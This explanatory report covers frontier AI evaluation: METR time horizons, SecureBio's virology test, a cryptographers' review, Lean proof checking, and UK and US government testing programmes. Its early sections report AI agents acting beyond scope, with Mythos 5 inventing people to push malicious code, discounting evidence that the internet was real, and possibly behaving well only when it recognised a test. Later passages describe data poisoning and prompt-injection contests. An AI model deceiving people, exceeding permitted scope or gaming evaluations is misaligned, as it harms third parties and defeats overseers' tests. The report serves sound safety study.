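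Such failures are hard to catch by sampling. Irregular estimates that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, an evaluator who carefully read 300 runs would have a 97% chance of finding nothing, and would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In its first search, Anthropic covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but missed a fourth that it discovered in August while assembling records for METR.

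AISI's own incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the developers' filters, to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

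Some task instructions contained a mistake that made the solution look impossible within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with the faulty instructions. The mistake does not fully explain the behavior, since agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people because it had not thought the warning necessary. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its security staff noticed the problem through general monitoring of network traffic, then stopped all the runs within an hour.

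Anthropic at first described the incidents with Irregular as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, but withdrew that view in September after a longer investigation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned selectively and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have relied on the model's statements about what it believed.

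The corrective measures address both the environment and the instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every test.
- The model itself first looks for ways out, under close human supervision and without an internet connection.
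- Someone confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.
- A monitor follows the run as it happens, ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope, and alerts a person.

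AISI is making similar changes and will require staff to justify internet access each time. Irregular plans to check its fictional names continually, because someone can register a matching domain at any time.

Containment makes some tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that certain scenarios lose their point without it. A model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed with a connection, so evaluators should say which they tested. Monitoring also has limits. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But separate monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because they treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

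Better training may reduce the danger, but evaluation awareness complicates tests of whether it has. In Anthropic's simulated version of one such task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models took such an action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of the AISI incident, and both found that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that improved training had contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they had recognised the test.

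## Specialist evaluators and expert review panels

Scientists who test frontier models outside academies and governments often have no answer key, so they need another standard. METR compares models with skilled people doing the same tasks, while SecureBio asks virologists to write questions and then tests models and other experts on them. If a company announces a discovery, a panel of specialists may review it. Mathematicians can go further and check some results by computer, whether a person or a model found them.

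### METR's comparison with skilled people

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes an expert ten hours, but it is as likely to fail as to succeed.

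To estimate a horizon, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It also runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The model then has a 33% chance at a 16-hour task and an 80% chance at a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is two hours. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only half an hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how far anyone can rely on them.

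*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, had shown a doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth per year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas the best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

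Models are easiest to train on work that a computer can mark, so METR also set tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on judgement tasks too, but the 27-hour figure does not apply to such tasks.

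METR used public models for this report, so it did not depend on a developer for evidence, but the results may not apply to stronger internal models. For METR's October assessment of AI research inside Anthropic, by contrast, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

#### How firm the numbers are

The human times are a weak point. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks of 27 hours would take 2,430 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one expert. There were also too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times in the previous version.

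When models pass nearly all the tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

METR's human times also leave out failed attempts. A pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that including them raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

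Even a correct doubling time does not mean progress is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

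The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In January, METR noted that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are also shorter in real work. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because he derived the METR-style figures from the models' scores on another index. Still, a model plausibly does better on a self-contained task with a clear goal than on a project inside a company, where much of the difficulty may be finding out what colleagues want.

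The evidence for rapid growth on software tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular time horizon. A 27-hour horizon does not show that a model can replace an employee for three working days.

### SecureBio's test for virologists

METR can use a computer to test whether a program works, but computers can't judge whether advice about a failed virology experiment is good. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, therefore relied on people who do such experiments.

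The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 troubleshooting questions that combine text and images. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to them. Many of the questions depend on practical knowledge that people learn in a laboratory and seldom write down, so they measure useful help better than textbook questions, which a model can often answer from memory. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 tied on the test when each question had only one correct option.

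For the human baseline, expert virologists answered questions chosen to match their specialities and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1% on the harder version, where o3 scored 44% and outscored 94% of the experts.

The experts' score looks low partly because an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one. Suppose a question has five options, and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75 to the power of 5). A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time would score 44%. A moderate advantage on each option can therefore nearly double the score. The model's lead is still real, but it would be misleading to describe the model as "twice as good as a virologist".

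Strict marking also makes the answer key more important. If one option is disputable, a competent virologist can lose all credit for the question by disagreeing with the person who wrote it.

The test is useful mainly because it compares a model with the people someone would otherwise have to ask for help. It does not show whether a beginner could follow the model's advice, or would have the equipment and skill to carry it out. Researchers would need an uplift study for that, preferably in a laboratory and with a harmless organism. The 2025 score also does not describe current models, which are probably better at such questions.

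### The cryptographers' review of Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026, Anthropic had mathematical results that might have weakened the encryption meant to protect data from future quantum computers. It needed specialists to work out how serious the results were before publishing them.

The results concern lattice cryptography. To break a typical lattice system, an attacker has to find secret numbers from a set of equations, each of which contains a small random error. A computer could easily solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows a practical method for solving them with errors and hundreds of unknowns. Some systems use equations with a repeating structure, which is more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices of this kind.

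#### Who reviewed them

The reviewers called themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Academic and industry cryptographers set up the group themselves, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. No academy or government appointed them. The group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, posted about the site on social media, then wrote that the group was independent and did not belong to Anthropic.

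CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, including MIT, Stanford and the National University of Singapore, and a few work in industry. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design the systems on which both US standards are based. A national academy would have had to consider whether that was a conflict of interest, but CIRG's statement has no declarations of interest. Excluding everyone with a stake in lattices would probably have excluded most of the people able to judge the attack. It is also reassuring that the panel strongly recommended that standards bodies approve more systems based on designs other than lattices, even if they are less efficient.

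CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states that Anthropic shared results with "several of us" on 16 November. The panel published its assessment on 30 November, the day Anthropic released the results. Some members therefore had two weeks to review them, and others may have had less. The National Academies' biology committee took about nine months, but it had to cover a whole field, while CIRG had to review a handful of results and answer one urgent question.

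#### What they concluded

The main result was a new quantum attack on structured lattices that runs in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows roughly like n to the power log n, where n is the size of each structured part of the problem. This is much slower than exponential growth. If n doubles from 256 to 512, 2 to the power n rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while n to the power log n (with base-2 logarithms) rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

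The simple formula makes the attack look far more dangerous to the standards, which use n = 256, than it is, because it leaves out enormous constants and other factors. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The standards also gain security by adding more structured parts while keeping n fixed, so the attack's advantage at large n does not carry over directly.

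The panel nonetheless expected improvements to the attack in the near future and did not know whether they would threaten the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older ones. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and designing software so that a broken system is easy to replace.

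CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost, which probably helped it finish in two weeks. Other cryptographers can check the estimate now that the attack is public.

The company's negative results are harder to check. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either type with an ordinary computer. CIRG took the first result, together with other findings that strengthened the theory, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. However, the value of a failed search as evidence depends on the effort behind it, and a report that no attack was found would read the same after a week of half-hearted attempts as after a year of determined ones. The panel sensibly asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each.

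#### The response

NIST (2026), which issued the two standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk systems. NIST was defending its own standards, so it helped that an outside group had already published its reasoning.

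CIRG's conclusion covers only what Anthropic showed it. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). Britain's cybersecurity agency said those discoveries were separate from the lattice results, so someone who had read only the panel's statement could have underestimated the risk.

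The panel's launch also caused some of the alarm it was meant to prevent. Its website appeared amid rumours of a breakthrough and promised a "forthcoming statement", which people took as a sign of disaster. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the group but notes this irony. A permanent panel with published procedures would attract less attention when it met, and would not have to explain in the middle of a crisis who had set it up.

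### The check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

Knodel also observes that formally verifying a proof does not establish what the result means for security. Computers had checked Anthropic's lattice proofs, but the panel still had to judge whether the attack was practical. A computer check can settle much more when the claim is purely mathematical.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months, yet mathematicians certified it as correct the next day.

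Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. The check works the same way whether the numbers came from a professor, a lucky guess or a machine known to give deceptive answers.

Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into very small steps, and a program called the kernel accepts each one only if it follows from the rules of logic and the steps before it. Mathematicians therefore don't need to know or trust the person who wrote a proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thinks mathematicians' favorite thing about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met.

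"The computer accepted it" is not quite enough, because the code might prove something other than the advertised theorem. Eight days before the proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about Lean proofs produced by AI, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) recounts. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

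- **Is the statement correct?** The proof used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before. Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built the whole library without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
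- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

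The checkers worked on the exported file of proof steps, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists many of the individual checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped to check a proof that another Anthropic system had helped to find. This hardly matters here, because anyone who distrusts Claude can run the same checkers without it, and others did, but it would be a serious objection in a safety test.

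The proof had been confirmed correct, but KIberblick wrote on 22 November that nobody yet understood it. A 76,000-line version followed three days later. Checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed this version, which mathematicians have a better chance of learning something from.

#### Why a safety claim is different

Nobody can yet publish a similar proof that a frontier model is safe. Such a proof would be very useful because outsiders could check it in an afternoon, without access to the developer's staff or any need to trust them.

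A claim such as "this model will not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon" has no agreed mathematical form to prove, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have stated precisely but not yet proved. Someone would have to define "novice" and "meaningful help", and a developer that wrote its own definitions could choose ones its model was sure to satisfy.

The claim also depends on facts about the world. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on what the person already knows, what equipment they have and what they can find elsewhere. These facts have to be measured because they cannot be derived from axioms.

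Even a precise claim about the model alone, such as that it never produces a certain sentence, would be extremely hard to prove. A model that reads text in units from a vocabulary of 50,000 can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 units. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so a proof would have to cover them all by reasoning about the billions of numbers produced by training, which nobody designed to be easy to analyze.

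Narrower guarantees are more realistic. Engineers can prove some properties of ordinary software, so they might prove that a program enclosing a model never opens a connection to the internet. But the proof would assume that someone had installed the program with the right settings. In the Irregular incidents, a misunderstanding over internet access caused much of the trouble, and such a proof would not have prevented it.

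### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what someone needs to know and how long the results need to stay useful. METR's approach suits a government or company that wants to know how fast models are improving, because it can measure years of models on the same scale. However, evaluators must keep adding longer tasks and timing people on them. A test like SecureBio's is better for assessing a specific danger, but it becomes less useful as a warning once models outperform the experts.

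A panel is well suited to a single surprising claim whose consequences are disputed. It can give an answer in weeks and explain it to people outside the field, but someone may overturn that answer with a better attack the following month. Formal checking takes longer to prepare because experts must first agree on the statement to be checked and build the tools. The checking itself is then quick, and the result remains valid when a new model comes out.

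## Government testing programmes and their use of outside scientists

Governments test frontier models with simulated break-ins, expert-written questions and other methods that non-profit evaluators also use. Governments' main advantage over these evaluators is that developers often give them access to a model before its release. Outside scientists help as contractors, grant holders, guest researchers and contestants, but officials decide what to test and usually what to publish. Britain and the United States now differ sharply in how much they publish.

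### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. No law requires developers to give the institute access to their models, so it negotiates with each company. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from universities and AI companies.

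AISI also funds outside research. In 2025, its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, and its Alignment Project began with more than £15 million from backers including Anthropic. These grants pay for new methods of testing and controlling AI, but they do not entitle scientists to see unreleased models, because only the developer can allow that.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its AI agents acted against real people in July 2026. It resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, supported the work. The pause shows a drawback of relying on one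 well-funded institute, because a fault in AISI's own set-up stopped it running some of its most important tests for about two months.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier approved of the lessons AISI drew from the incident. "This is a good group," he said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He was commenting on AISI's published report and had not investigated the incident himself.

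### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak path for the models to find.

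#### Set-up

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows account systems, for corporate work, management and research. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that blocks suspicious activity on individual computers).

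Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The model could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the research system's built-in administrator and gave no further guidance. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

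#### Results

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both successful models did original security research. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

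The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, comes from one run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Even so, $168 is very little for a break-in of this kind.

If the twelve runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But AISI used the same network for all twelve runs, so the result is strong evidence about Zero Energy and much weaker evidence about other networks.

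#### Limits

AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect ordinary use. It also reported several ways the network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's.

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without completing the earlier stage of the attack, breaking into the outward-facing computers. The comparison between the models still holds if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, but the test does not show that the Astra models could have completed the skipped stage.

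AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which protects login secrets, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The computers lacked the latest security updates. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. A 15-hour intrusion would give defenders at a real company a lot of time to notice it.

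Some of the other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and had no real users or old, neglected systems, which attackers often exploit. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI noted that the models might perform better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

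#### The part played by outsiders

The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the NCSC, another part of the government, reviewed its security design. Neither Zorz nor Constantin mentions any university or academy scientists being involved in the project.

SpecterOps joined OpenAI's partner network on 5 November (SpecterOps, 2026), five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no sign that this affected the result, and most of the design work must have been finished by then. But a national academy would expect a committee member to disclose such a tie.

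Constantin reported that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November and rated its hacking ability "Critical". AISI published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and considered them to support that rating for both Astra models. OpenAI could have used the findings before the launch, but the public saw them about two weeks after it. AISI expects to test other companies' models too, so the Zero Energy results do not yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

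### The US centre and its three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "censorship and regulations" had been justified on national security grounds for too long, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

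By October 2026, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not mean the centre tests only systems smarter than people.

#### What it is supposed to do

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. These tests are meant to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

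Under the same mandate, CAISI is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A small office therefore both tests American companies and promotes their interests, which is awkward when it compares American models with Chinese ones. For instance, CAISI found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American models. The finding may well be right, and outsiders can check it because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but it would be more credible from a body with no stake in the outcome.

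#### Agreements and the TRAINS group

The centre signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). By then, five of the leading American developers had agreed to show it unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, so the centre's access depends on the companies' cooperation.

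Few of the centre's own staff could judge a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, but other agencies had people who could. In November 2024, the centre set up TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring these agencies together. The founding members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint red-teaming.

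TRAINS is a group of government bodies, but it involves some scientists outside the civil service through the Department of Energy, which brought in ten national laboratories. Universities and companies run most such laboratories under contract. Their scientists are not government employees, although the government pays for their work and controls their access to classified information.

#### Reporting to the White House

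On 12 October 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

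The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also running the centre.

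The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt probably began over the summer. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

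The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line, it said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers to report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. Both news stories rely on unnamed sources, but probably not the same ones, because The Information cited a serving White House official and the Associated Press cited former officials.

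The centre was always close to politics, since it belongs to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. The halt in publication seems a more serious problem than this reporting line, because outsiders need to see results to use them or check them for signs of political influence.

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret cyber tests

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it directs agencies to protect federal systems from attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security. One part of the order sets up a procedure for testing how well new models can hack:

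1. A small group of national security officials develops a secret benchmark of hacking ability and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks participating developers to make such a model available for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", a group meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure.

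Thirty days is far longer than the week that AISI and Apollo each had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is a maximum, and developers can decline to take part.

The administration finished the framework for these tests by its 1 August deadline, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. It invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting at the White House. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official gave no immediate details of the measures the government would use or how it would report results. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

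On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still had not released the framework, and it does not appear to have done so since. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office later refused to produce the key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

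The NSA does not name the participants either. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public therefore cannot tell whether a model that a company releases without comment passed the test, failed it or was never tested.

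Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about, and developers could train their models on it. But neither reason applies to a list of participating companies, the number of models tested or an explanation of how a developer can challenge a result. AISI managed to publish a technical report on Zero Energy that described the defences, the results and its own mistakes.

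#### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving the NSA's director authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch an error. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that work for the government under long-term agreements.

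The proposal is practical because these centres already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience of working with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. However, the centres depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which would appoint them, includes the NSA. They would probably be good at finding technical errors, but they may be reluctant to embarrass a department that provides most of their income.

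The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order gives none. Access to an advanced model before its release is valuable, and without criteria nobody can tell whether the government has granted it fairly.

### How outside scientists take part

#### Contracts and grants

Institutes hire or fund outsiders when they lack a skill or want more research than their staff can do. Contractors build what the institute specifies, as SpecterOps did when it helped with Zero Energy. Scientists funded by grants have more freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers. Contractors usually see more of the testing than grant recipients do, but they often have less control over what happens to the results.

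#### Joint experiments

In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment on data poisoning. They trained models of four sizes and found that about 250 doctored documents could plant a hidden weakness in any of them, causing the model to produce gibberish when given a certain phrase. Training the models from scratch let the team control all of their training data, which outsiders cannot do with a finished frontier model, but it limited the experiment to models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

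#### Shared methods

AISI publishes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in January 2026. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test. When many people use the same code, they are more likely to notice a mistake, but one they miss can affect many results at once.

#### Competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. In a hijacking attack, the attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them and, for example, send the attacker its user's private data. CAISI and AISI helped analyse the results, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes.

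More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most secure models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that worked on weaker models were not particularly likely to work on the most secure ones. Testers with little time might therefore benefit from developing attacks on the most secure model available and then trying them on the others.

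An institute could not easily hire 400 attackers with such varied ideas. CAISI advised on the analysis and in return will receive contest data, including the attackers' methods, which it can use to improve its own tests. Several developers whose models came under attack were also partners in the research, so the study was not a fully independent check on them.

#### Secondments and guest researchers

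Scientists can also work inside an institute for a time. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, has served as a research director at AISI. In December 2025, CAISI invited outside experts to join it through federal hiring, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. It needed them for 17 tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

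A guest researcher may see models and data that a developer would never give an academic, but while there is part of the government's team and must follow its secrecy rules. Someone who spends a year at an institute and then returns to a university may know about a problem but be unable to publish it.

#### Outside review

Government testers sometimes submit their work to journals. In December 2025, AISI staff and university researchers published an experiment in *Science* that tested how well chatbots could change the political views of nearly 77,000 British participants. The journal's reviewers could ask for changes before publication, and other scientists could then examine the methods.

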